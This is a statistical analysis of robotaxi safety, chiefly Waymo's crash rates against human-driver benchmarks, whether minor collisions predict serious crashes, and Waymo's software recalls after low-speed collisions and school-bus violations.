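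However, those companies' clean records are weak evidence that a high intervention rate is harmless. Mercedes-Benz and Bosch had each driven less than 2,500 miles, so each would most likely have hit nothing even at the collision rate Miller said Uber had. Cruise drove more and also had frequent disengagements in its early reports, but Fortune (2019) notes that it used two operators in each car. Cruise's record fits the idea that a second operator makes immature software safer to test, though one company can't prove it.

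Journalists had a reason to look for internal warnings at Uber because someone had died, and nobody knows how many managers at other companies sent similar emails that were not followed by a death. Miller's email therefore can't be used to estimate how often such a warning precedes a death. But before the crash, he had complained about poor supervision and the loss of the second operator, and the NTSB later found that both had contributed to the danger.

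The intervention rate showed that Uber's software needed frequent human help, so safety depended heavily on the operators. The phone violations, the unchecked cameras and Miller's email showed that Uber could not rely on those operators to pay attention. Together, these facts were good reasons to stop testing until Uber had restored the second operator and investigated the outstanding incidents, even though nobody could have calculated the probability of a death.

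## Crash types and severities of robotaxis compared with human drivers

Uber's test fleet had too few crashes to show whether its mix of minor and serious crashes resembled that of human drivers. Waymo has a far longer record and publishes its crash rates at several levels of severity, alongside human rates for the same cities. We can use these figures to check whether the ratio of minor to serious crashes among human drivers would have predicted the robotaxis' serious crashes.

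### How Waymo builds its comparison

Waymo produces the comparison itself, but its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Waymo takes its crashes from its reports to NHTSA and sorts them by outcome. An injury crash is one in which anyone reports an injury. An airbag crash is one in which an airbag deploys in any vehicle involved. A serious crash is one with a K (fatal) or A (suspected serious) injury in the police report. Waymo classifies each crash by its worst injury, even if the injured person was in another car.

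The serious category depends on police reports, which Waymo requests only for crashes that it reported to NHTSA as serious or fatal. Waymo could therefore miss a crash that it reported as moderate but an officer graded A. If a requested report has not arrived, Waymo marks the case as unknown.

Waymo calculates its human benchmark from police-reported crashes and estimated mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then adjusts the benchmark for where its cars drive. For example, if human drivers have six crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre, their overall rate is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving in the centre should be compared with a human rate of 4.8 instead. Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day because the mileage data are annual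 averages.

Waymo also adjusts human drivers' injury-crash rate upward to account for the 32% of injury crashes missing from police records, but it does not adjust the rates for airbag or serious crashes in this way.

The least severe robotaxi collisions have no good human benchmark. Waymo (2025) stopped comparing crashes with any property damage after NHTSA's June 2025 rule change, because the new rule exempts some light bumps from reporting and no human data set leaves out the same ones. Of Waymo's reported collisions, 41% had a Delta-V under 1 mph (ranging from 34% in Austin to 43% in San Francisco), and this share has no reliable human equivalent either.

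### Results over 271.3 million miles

Waymo publishes percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, which together imply the following counts through June 2026:

| Outcome | Waymo vehicles | Expected at the human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

The city figures also imply three serious crashes, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. The exact 95% confidence interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction in serious crashes could plausibly be from 85% to 99%.

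The reductions vary much more by type of crash. These are the injury crashes:

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Side-to-side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
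| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| All others | 20 | 3 | 85% |

The rows add up to 167 Waymo crashes, not 183. The missing 16 are probably head-on and reversing collisions, which Waymo's injury chart omits.

Front-to-rear crashes make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes but only 17% of the benchmark's. Intersection crashes make up 8% of Waymo's and 39% of the benchmark's. Kusano and colleagues, who are Waymo researchers, found a similar pattern in a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles. Waymo's summary of that paper gives a 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives an 85% reduction in suspected serious injuries.

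The 48% reduction in front-to-rear crashes is close to the 50% expected if robotaxis never ran into the car ahead but other drivers hit them from behind as often as they hit each other. This is because a typical rear-end collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the benchmark, one that strikes and one that is struck. Better driving by the robotaxi can prevent nearly all the collisions in which it would strike another car, but has much less effect on those in which it is struck.

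Airbag data support this reading. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed occurred at a rate of 0.29 per million miles, and those in which the Waymo's airbag deployed occurred at a rate of 0.05. The Waymo's airbag therefore deployed in about one in six airbag crashes, compared with about two in three for human drivers' vehicles. Front airbags respond to frontal impacts, so a driver who runs into the back of a Waymo may set off their own airbag but not the Waymo's.

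### Waymo's pyramid and the human one

The counts give a direct comparison of how many injury crashes accompany each serious one:

| | Waymo | Humans, with underreporting correction | Humans, police reports only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 183 | 1,024 | About 697 |
| Serious crashes | 3 | 58 | 58 |
| Share serious | 1.6% | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Injury crashes per serious crash | 61 | 18 | 12 |

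If Waymo's 183 injury crashes had been serious as often as human drivers' injury crashes are, about ten would have been serious, using the human ratio corrected for underreporting. The uncorrected ratio from police reports gives 15. Both forecasts are well above the actual count of three. The underreporting correction greatly changes the forecast, even though it has nothing to do with how Waymo's cars drive. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would also be smaller, at about 74% instead of 82%.

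Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the 95% interval for Waymo's serious share is 0.3% to 4.7%, and its upper end is just below the corrected human figure. The difference in crash types is a better explanation. Rear-end collisions are now the main source of Waymo's injuries, but they accounted for only 5% of fatal crashes on similar roads in the national data that Schwall and colleagues used. Waymo has eliminated most of the intersection, pedestrian and single-vehicle crashes, which kill far more people than rear-end collisions.

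But the result depends heavily on a count of three, and at least four serious-looking crashes have happened since the data ended:

- In July 2026, a car in Los Angeles struck a pedestrian, crossed the centre line and hit a Waymo. The pedestrian was seriously injured, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, an entry in an online register of incidents.
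- In September, a speeding SUV crossed three lanes of traffic in Los Angeles and hit a Waymo head-on. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the company's report, which lists an alleged serious injury to the SUV's driver.
- In October, a speeding car in Atlanta hit an SUV and then a Waymo that had stopped to avoid it. Two of the car's passengers alleged serious injuries, according to The Machine Record.
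- In November, an oncoming car in Phoenix hit a stationary Waymo and pushed it into a second one. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* cites a local report that the striking driver was in critical condition.

If the police grade all four as serious, Waymo's count will rise from three vehicles to eight. At its early 2026 pace, the fleet would have driven about 75 million more miles by mid-November and had about 50 more injury crashes. Its serious-crash rate would still be about 89% below the human benchmark. But about 3.4% of its injury crashes would be serious, and the interval of 1.5% to 6.7% includes the human share of 5.7%. The evidence that Waymo has few serious crashes is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the serious share of its injury crashes differs from the human share.

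How well the human crash pyramid fits Waymo also depends on which severity levels are compared. Waymo has 44 airbag crashes for every 100 injury crashes, and the corrected human benchmark has 43, so the pyramid appears to fit well on that ratio alone.

Applying a human ratio to robotaxis is safer when done separately for each crash type, as the crash-mix formula requires, but it can still mislead. Human front-to-rear crashes include many in which the driver failed to brake and hit the car ahead. In nearly all of Waymo's front-to-rear crashes, another driver failed to brake and hit the Waymo. If robotaxis drive more on freeways, where impacts are faster, a ratio calculated from city streets could also predict too few serious crashes rather than too many.

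### The insurance institute's independent count

The best outside check comes from IIHS, which insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) details its finding that 22% of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 were likely police-reportable. Two of the three researchers had to agree on how to code each crash narrative. The 22% consists of 80 crashes they judged reportable and 79 they marked as "maybe". Including the "maybe" crashes is a cautious choice because it makes the robotaxis look worse.

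Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That rate was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. This is close to Waymo's own estimate of 82%, although Teoh and colleagues did not correct for unreported human crashes and defined the comparison areas differently.

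The narratives also show that the most common contacts differ greatly from severe ones. Across all companies, the researchers judged 7% of 94 reversing crashes police-reportable, compared with 72% of 36 T-bone crashes. The police-reportable share rose from 14% when the automated vehicle was stationary to 43% when it was travelling at 11 to 44 mph. Reversing crashes made up about one-eighth of the sample, but a company could eliminate them with little effect on its serious-crash rate.

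Waymo's driverless cars struck the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often, but that estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no reduction. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found the same imbalance across all companies. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human crashes.

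Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is very weak evidence because it comes from two crashes in about half a million miles. The San Francisco figure is harder to explain because Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes there.

Much of the disagreement comes from the human benchmarks. Removing the underreporting correction from Waymo's figures allows a rough comparison:

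| City | Human injury crashes per million miles, IIHS | Waymo's benchmark without the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.44 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 4.56 |

The two benchmarks nearly match in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's San Francisco benchmark is more than three times the IIHS figure. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's approach matches its service better, but it makes the result depend on a model. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,024 injury crashes in Waymo's benchmark. Replacing San Francisco's rate with the IIHS figure while keeping the underreporting correction would lower the overall reduction from 82% to about 71%, which is still large.

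San Francisco's police records also seem to omit many minor crashes. Of the human drivers' crashes that IIHS counted, 53% in San Francisco involved injuries, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Relying on San Francisco's records would therefore understate both the share of human drivers' crashes that are minor and Waymo's advantage in total crashes there.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims allow a comparison that depends less on crash reports. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers in the same areas. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reports nine property-damage claims where human drivers would have had 78 (88% fewer), and two injury claims where they would have had 26 (92% fewer). Waymo also had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury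 claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment.

This study's strength is that other people decide whether to file a claim and adjusters decide who was responsible. But Waymo co-wrote it, and with only two injury claims, the results are compatible with a reduction as small as 72%. Both claims were still pending, and one arose from a crash in which a driver fleeing the police hit several vehicles and two pedestrians, so Waymo may not have had to pay that claim.

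Human drivers had one injury claim for every three property claims. Waymo had two injury claims and nine property claims, which is far too few to show whether the ratios differ.

### Empty cars, blame and slower roads

Robotaxis may have fewer injury crashes partly because they often have nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Of those, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with passengers. If the empty cars had caused injuries as often as the occupied ones, Waymo would have had roughly 40% more injury crashes. The same increase would reduce the 82% advantage in the June 2026 results to about 75%.

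Empty cars have a larger effect on measures of how severe crashes are once they happen. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found that 28% of driverless crashes above a minimum severity involved an injury, compared with 44% for occupied robotaxis and 66% for human drivers. Empty vehicles thus explained about 42% of the gap between robotaxis and human drivers. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside and that its airbag crashes are also down 82%. This is a good reply to the claim that its safety record is an illusion, but empty cars still affect the pyramid's ratio of minor to serious crashes.

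The results count every crash, regardless of who caused it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes with an injury or airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them. In 24 more, someone hit a stopped Waymo from another direction or hit a moving one. Waymo seemed to have made a mistake in only a handful, usually by stopping in a bad place.

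These judgements rely largely on Waymo's accounts. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* tested a language model on such accounts. In 26 cases, the recorded contact points showed that the automated vehicle was the striking one, but the model identified it as such in only seven. Excluding crashes that Waymo didn't cause could also hide real faults, such as needless braking.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out one of the most worrying cases in the review. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway that it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. No vehicle touched the Waymo, so it did not count as a "crashed vehicle". Police data also leave out untouched vehicles, so the comparison is fair, but an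 engineer looking for precursors to serious crashes should give this case high priority.

Road type may also account for some of the difference in severity. Both comparisons exclude freeways, but speed limits vary on other roads. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. None of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, where at least 20% of human crashes occurred. Nobody has the mileage needed to separate the effect of safer driving from the effect of slower roads.

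### The count of deaths

At least two fatal crashes have involved a driverless Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding SUV in San Francisco ran into cars waiting at a red light, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park. The impact threw the rider into the path of another car.

Teoh and colleagues' data imply that human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles on surface streets in these cities. This estimate is higher than the three deaths implied by the national rate because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and excludes freeways, which are safer per mile. If six is the correct expectation, chance alone would produce two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not statistically significant by the usual standard.

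Both fatal crashes count as serious under Waymo's definition, so they make up two of its three serious crashes. In the human benchmark, only about one serious crash in ten would be fatal. Waymo's higher proportion may be due to chance, or its screening may miss some disabling injuries, which are easier to overlook than deaths. After correction for underreporting, about 1% of human injury crashes in the IIHS data were fatal. At that rate, about two of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would be fatal, which matches the actual number. But human ratios would also predict more than three times as many serious crashes as Waymo had. With so few fatal and serious crashes, the match on fatal ones could easily be luck.

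## Whether Waymo's minor-collision and injury-crash rates move together

The human ratio of minor to serious crashes fits Waymo's record poorly at some levels of severity, but Waymo's fleet could still have a stable ratio of its own, which would be enough to forecast serious crashes from minor ones. If the fleet always had ten minor collisions for every injury crash, a quarter with 20% more minor collisions per million miles should also have about 20% more injury crashes per million miles, and cities with high rates of one should have high rates of the other.

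Waymo's record so far is too limited to confirm or rule out such a ratio. Waymo has now had enough injury crashes to compare periods and cities, but consistent counts of minor collisions are hard to find, and three serious crashes are too few to show a trend.

A fair test has to count minor collisions and injury crashes separately. Every injury crash is also a reported collision, so total collisions tend to rise and fall with injury crashes even if the number of minor collisions doesn't change.

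### Running totals hide change

Each Waymo release covers all its driverless miles since 2020, not just the latest quarter. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% in the data through December 2025, March 2026 and June 2026. When it announced the March figures, Waymo (2026) stressed the "consistency of safety performance" while its service expanded to airports and across the Bay Area.

Some of that consistency comes from overlap between the releases, because 77% of the miles in the March release were already in the December one. If the injury-crash rate had doubled in the new miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 78%.

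Subtracting one running total from the next gives a clearer picture. Waymo's figures imply 156 injury crashes through March 2026 and 183 through June, so 27 happened in between, over 50.7 million miles:

27 ÷ 50.7 = 0.53 injury crashes per million miles

That is lower than the rate of 0.71 through December, but crash counts vary by chance even when the risk is constant. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, the 95% confidence interval for a count of 27 is 17.8 to 39.3. Dividing by the mileage gives a rate between 0.35 and 0.77. That range includes 0.71, so the true rate may not have changed.

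Waymo doesn't publish the quarterly figures below, which come from the same subtraction. They cover only Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, because Waymo added all of Atlanta's past mileage to the comparison at once in the March release.

| Period | Million miles | Injury crashes | Rate per million miles (95% interval) | Airbag crashes | Rate per million miles (95% interval) | Serious crashes |
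|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through December 2025 | 170.7 | 122 | 0.71 (0.59–0.85) | 48 | 0.28 (0.21–0.37) | 3 |
| January–March 2026 | 44.5 | 29 | 0.65 (0.44–0.94) | 17 | 0.38 (0.22–0.61) | 0 |
| April–June 2026 | 47.5 | 25 | 0.53 (0.34–0.78) | 13 | 0.27 (0.15–0.47) | 0 |

Between January and March, the injury rate was lower than before and the airbag rate was higher. Between April and June, both fell. All these changes are small enough to be chance, so neither quarter is good evidence for or against a stable ratio between the two rates. Over the half-year, the injury rate was 18% below the earlier rate, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four.

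EVMagz reported that Waymo had 79% fewer airbag crashes than the human benchmark over the 96 million miles driven through June 2025. If the benchmark was close to its later value, that implies about 33 airbag crashes, leaving about 15 for the rest of 2025. The airbag crash rate would then have been roughly 0.20 per million miles in the second half of 2025, before rising to 0.38 in the next period and then falling to 0.27. The near-doubling is weak evidence of a real increase because it is based on about 15 crashes in one period and 17 in the next.

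### Changes in definitions and benchmarks

Subtraction works only if Waymo counts crashes the same way throughout, and Waymo changed its method in October 2024. NBC Bay Area reported that Waymo's first release, in September 2024, listed 192 collisions, 18 of them with an injury. In October, Waymo began to include injuries of unknown severity and reviewed its old cases. The release notes, Waymo (2025), list six earlier crashes that became injury crashes. Adding them would raise the injury count from 18 to 24 and lower the ratio of all collisions to injury crashes from about 11 to 8, without any change in how the cars drove.

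In the same release, Waymo began adjusting its human benchmark for location, which raised the injury benchmark from 2.97 to 3.84 crashes per million miles. That change alone would have moved a fleet with 0.7 injury crashes per million miles from 76% to 82% below the benchmark. Percentage reductions from before and after the release therefore can't form a single series.

The benchmark has kept changing since. In both the March and June 2026 releases, Waymo had one serious crash in Phoenix, a rate 89.5% below the human benchmark. This implies that human drivers would have had about 9.5 serious crashes over the miles in either release, even though the June release covered 11.6 million more. Waymo must have lowered the benchmark rate in between. Subtracting one release from the next therefore gives Waymo's new crashes, but not the number human drivers would have had over the added miles.

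Expansion into new areas can also change Waymo's injury rate, even if its driving stays the same. Between December 2025 and June 2026, Waymo's cumulative injury rate in the San Francisco area fell about 13%, from 0.77 to 0.67 per million miles. The human benchmark for the same area fell about 10%, from 7.47 to 6.71. One likely reason is that Waymo had spread from dense city streets to quieter parts of the Bay Area. If so, much of the apparent improvement there could come from easier roads.

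New cities change the overall average in the same way. The release through September 2025 added detailed results for Austin, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), and Atlanta followed in 2026. The comparison also excludes freeways, so the published rates will cover a shrinking share of the fleet's driving as freeway service grows.

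### Counting the minor collisions

Waymo's headline results now leave out almost all of the least severe collisions. A rule change in June 2025 ended Waymo's comparison of crashes with any damage. That month, Waymo also stopped displaying police-reported crashes on its main page, noting that California's police records systematically miss damage-only crashes.

Anyone can still count minor collisions from Waymo's published list of individual crashes, which gives each crash's date and marks those with an injury. But companies stopped having to report some minor bumps in mid-June 2025, so a consistent series would have to end then or leave out earlier bumps of the same kind. Injury and airbag crashes don't have this problem because companies must still report all of them.

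The main page gives the share of collisions with a Delta-V below 1 mph, which was 43% in the December 2025 release and 41% in the next two. The new reporting rule may account for the small drop. Whatever the cause, a lower share doesn't show that Waymo's cars had fewer minor collisions per mile. The share also falls when the rate of minor collisions rises but the rate of harder ones rises faster.

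The insurance institute's study gives a better comparison for earlier years. Teoh and colleagues list by year the driverless Waymo crashes that they judged police-reportable, including the "maybe" cases, and show how many involved a known injury. Subtracting the injury crashes leaves the milder ones:

| Waymo crashes per million miles (number of crashes) | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
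| All police-reportable | 1.75 (16) | 1.18 (47) | −33% |
| With a known injury | 0.66 (6) | 0.20 (8) | −70% |
| Without a known injury | 1.10 (10) | 0.98 (39) | −11% |

The rate of injury crashes fell by 70%, but the rate of milder police-reportable crashes fell by only about 11%, so a forecast based on the milder crashes would have greatly underpredicted the fall in injury crashes. The top two rows seem to support the pyramid because injury crashes and total police-reportable crashes both became much less common, but most of the fall in the total came from the injury crashes it includes. Both rates also fell within Phoenix and within San Francisco, so the move into new cities doesn't explain the falls.

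This is suggestive but not strong evidence against a stable ratio. If the true ratio had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. The bottom row may also include up to seven crashes for which the reports don't establish whether anyone was hurt. The milder crashes here are also more serious than the scrapes at the base of the pyramid. Teoh and colleagues judged another 308 of Waymo's driverless collisions too slight to report to the police, but they don't break those down by year.

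### Collisions per trip in California

In California, robotaxi companies separately report collisions, including minor ones, in quarterly filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates their passenger services. Robotaxi Tracker's *Waymo 2025 deployment data* compiles these filings and counts 266 Waymo collisions in the last quarter of 2025, or 7.1 per 100,000 completed trips, up from 6.2 in the previous quarter.

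This 15% increase is also uncertain. The tracker's trip figures imply about 165 collisions in the third quarter, and with counts of that size, the true change could be anywhere from a 6% fall to a 39% rise. To test the pyramid, a researcher would have to match these quarters to the dated injury crashes on Waymo's own list, because the injury fields in the state filings are too heavily redacted to be much help.

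Measuring collisions per trip instead of per mile creates another difficulty. If passengers take longer rides, collisions per trip will rise even if the cars are just as safe on every mile. Waymo is adding suburbs and airports, where rides are likely to be longer. Its trip requests in California also grew by 40% in that quarter, so the mix of journeys could have changed considerably.

These collisions might not predict injuries partly because of where they happen. The five census tracts with the most collisions in the last quarter were all in San Francisco County and had 26 in total, about 11 of them during a pickup or drop-off. A car that scrapes something while pulling up to the kerb is unlikely to hurt anyone. However, only one of those five tracts had been in the top five in the previous quarter, so the ranking of hotspots is mostly noise.

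### Comparing the five cities

Cities offer another way to test the pyramid, because the same company drives in all of them. These are Waymo's results through June 2026, in order of injury rate, with the serious crashes worked out from its percentages:

| City | Million miles | Injury crashes per million miles | Airbag crashes per million miles | Serious crashes | Collisions with Delta-V under 1 mph |
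|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0 | 40% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0 | 42% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 2 | 43% |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 1 | 39% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0 | 34% |

Injury crashes and airbag crashes rank the five cities differently, but neither ranking is reliable. Atlanta has the second-highest injury rate and the lowest airbag rate, while Phoenix is fourth for injuries and second for airbags. If all five cities had the same true injury rate, chance would produce differences at least this large about 18% of the time. The airbag rates differ too little to rank the cities meaningfully.

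In the announcement of the March figures, Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan argued that consistent results across locations strengthen Waymo's conclusions. This is a fair point about the comparison with human drivers, since injury crashes are between 65% and 90% below the benchmark in every city. But it doesn't show whether the pyramid holds, which depends on whether differences between cities at one level of severity match the differences at another.

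Los Angeles has Waymo's highest injury rate, with 58 injury crashes, but it has had no serious crashes and none in which the Waymo's own airbag deployed. The other cities with published figures had 13 of these airbag crashes. If the risk per mile were the same everywhere, there would be about a 2% chance that none of the 13 happened in Los Angeles. This is weak evidence, because it is the most striking of many possible comparisons and at least one was likely to look unusual by chance. But it suggests that a city can have many injury crashes without many violent impacts to the robotaxi, which could happen if a high proportion of the crashes are minor rear-end collisions.

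Based on the counts in Teoh and colleagues' study for 2021 to 2024, Waymo's police-reportable crashes without a known injury were most common in San Francisco, at 1.25 per million miles, followed by Phoenix at 0.85 and Los Angeles at 0.77. Los Angeles had the lowest rate of these milder crashes but the highest rate of injury crashes, the reverse of what the pyramid predicts. However, its rates were based on only four milder crashes and two injury crashes, too few to support a conclusion on their own. Los Angeles still has the highest injury-crash rate now that its count has reached 58, but equally recent minor-collision rates aren't available for any city. Austin is left out because it had only two police-reportable crashes in about half a million miles.

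In the same study, the ratio of minor collisions to police-reportable crashes varied by city, so a single ratio probably would not work everywhere. Across all companies, including supervised test cars, there were about two minor collisions for every police-reportable crash in Phoenix, more than four in San Francisco and almost seven in Los Angeles. The variation is partly due to which companies were involved, because a much higher share of Cruise's collisions than Waymo's were police-reportable. Still, an analyst who applied the Phoenix ratio to Los Angeles would have expected more than three times as many police-reportable crashes as there were.

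### Serious crashes are too rare to compare

Waymo's reduction in serious crashes rose from 85% in its study of 56.7 million miles to 95% in the June 2026 release. Both figures are based on very few serious crashes, probably two in the earlier study and three now. The percentage rose mainly because the fleet drove another 215 million miles with only one more serious crash.

Waymo has too few serious crashes to measure a quarterly trend. At its overall rate, it should have about 0.6 in a quarter with as much driving as April to June 2026. Even if the true rate tripled, about one such quarter in five would still have none. The absence of serious crashes in the first two quarters of 2026 is therefore very weak evidence about whether the rate has changed.

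Waymo's serious crashes may have become more frequent in the second half of 2026. If the police grade all four apparently serious crashes from July to November as serious, Waymo will have had seven in total. If the risk had stayed constant, there would be only about a 4% chance of at least four of the seven falling in those last few months. This comparison is rough because the four were counted based on injuries that companies or news reports described as serious, while the other three met the police definition.

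If those gradings hold, serious crashes became more common just after two quarters in which injury crashes seemed to become rarer, so the injury rate would not have predicted the increase. A count of kerbside scrapes is unlikely to have predicted it either, because another vehicle hit the Waymo in all four cases. Waymo's figures for July to September should show whether its injury rate rose at the same time.

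## Waymo recalls after low-speed collisions and traffic violations

Waymo's rate of minor collisions has not yet proved useful for predicting its serious crashes. A single minor event can still reveal a dangerous fault across the fleet, because the cars run much the same software. Waymo's recalls are the best public record of such faults, and most of the recalls followed a traffic violation or a collision that injured nobody.

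### How a minor event becomes a recall

A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice to NHTSA that a product has a safety defect, along with a plan to fix it. Waymo usually doesn't have to bring its cars in for a recall, because it owns the whole fleet and can update the software remotely. It has often finished the update before filing the notice.

The recall process starts when someone notices a crash or traffic violation. The Standing General Order requires Waymo to report crashes but not traffic violations, so NHTSA may learn of a violation from a journalist or a school district. Waymo's Field Safety Committee analyses the event and can order an update or keep the cars off certain roads. NHTSA can also open its own inquiry, called a preliminary evaluation, and demand information. Waymo's Safety Board then decides whether to file a defect report, which is required by a regulation called Part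 573. The report describes the defect, the events that revealed it and the remedy.

NHTSA's routine follow-up is mostly administrative. After one 2024 recall, NHTSA told Waymo to submit eight quarterly status reports. In another case, Waymo had only a temporary remedy, and NHTSA asked for an amended filing describing the final one. If the problem continues, the agency can open a recall query to examine whether the remedy worked.

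Waymo's filings list 100% of the affected vehicles as defective because the cars share their software. The number of recalled vehicles rose from 444 in February 2024 to 4,488 in November 2026 mainly because the fleet grew, so it doesn't measure how serious a recall is.

### A towed pickup, a utility pole and 16 barriers

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo approaching from behind in that lane hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Waymo's account, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), describes both as contacts at low relative speed with no injuries, but does not give the vehicles' speeds.

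Waymo's software wrongly predicted where the towed pickup would go. A towed vehicle normally follows the one in front, but this pickup's rear wheels were turned, and it stayed out of line with the tow truck. Waymo began updating the 444 affected cars nine days after the collisions and finished on January 12, 2024. It discussed the collisions with NHTSA five times before deciding in February to issue a recall.

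Two collisions within minutes with such an odd combination of vehicles suggest that any Waymo in that position would have made the same mistake, whereas a single collision could have been bad luck.

The utility-pole recall began with one collision. On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo in Phoenix was pulling over at low speed in an alley when it hit a wooden pole, damaging the car. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide:

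- The pole stood within the road, and Waymo's map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

A damage score is apparently an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do. A car needs an estimate like this to brake for a pole but not for a plastic bag. Waymo updated the software to respond better to poles and added the missing edges to its maps. All 672 cars had both changes by June 6, which was 16 days after the collision.

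Waymo took much longer to address collisions with gates and chains. NHTSA opened an inquiry in May 2024, citing seven such collisions since December 2022. Waymo later disclosed nine more, the last in December 2024. None of the 16 injured anyone, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Waymo attributes the collisions to how the software either detected the barrier or responded to it, but doesn't say how many were of each kind or how fast the vehicles were going.

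Waymo says it was already working on the problem when NHTSA intervened. It released the main fix in November 2024, nearly two years after the first of the 16 collisions, and all 1,212 affected cars had it by December 26. Waymo filed the recall in May 2025. The last collision happened while Waymo was still distributing the update, so it isn't clear whether that car had the new software. Waymo claims only that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions.

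### Stopped school buses

US drivers generally must stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and down its other side, passing close to students getting off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency learned of the incident from a media report. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, NHTSA reasoned that other such incidents were likely.

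According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo knew of 12 citations involving school buses between September 25 and November 14. An interaction between two parts of the software caused the violations. Waymo had long designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release it distributed widely in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on.

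Waymo updated the affected cars between November 5 and 17, filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December, and reported no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But Austin's school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had made the changes. The district asked Waymo to stay away from schools when children were arriving or leaving.

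Some of those November incidents might have involved cars that hadn't yet received the update, but that can't explain the incidents of January 12 and 14, 2026, which the NTSB is investigating along with others in Austin. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on November 6, 2026. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after the remedy date. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 documented violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing.

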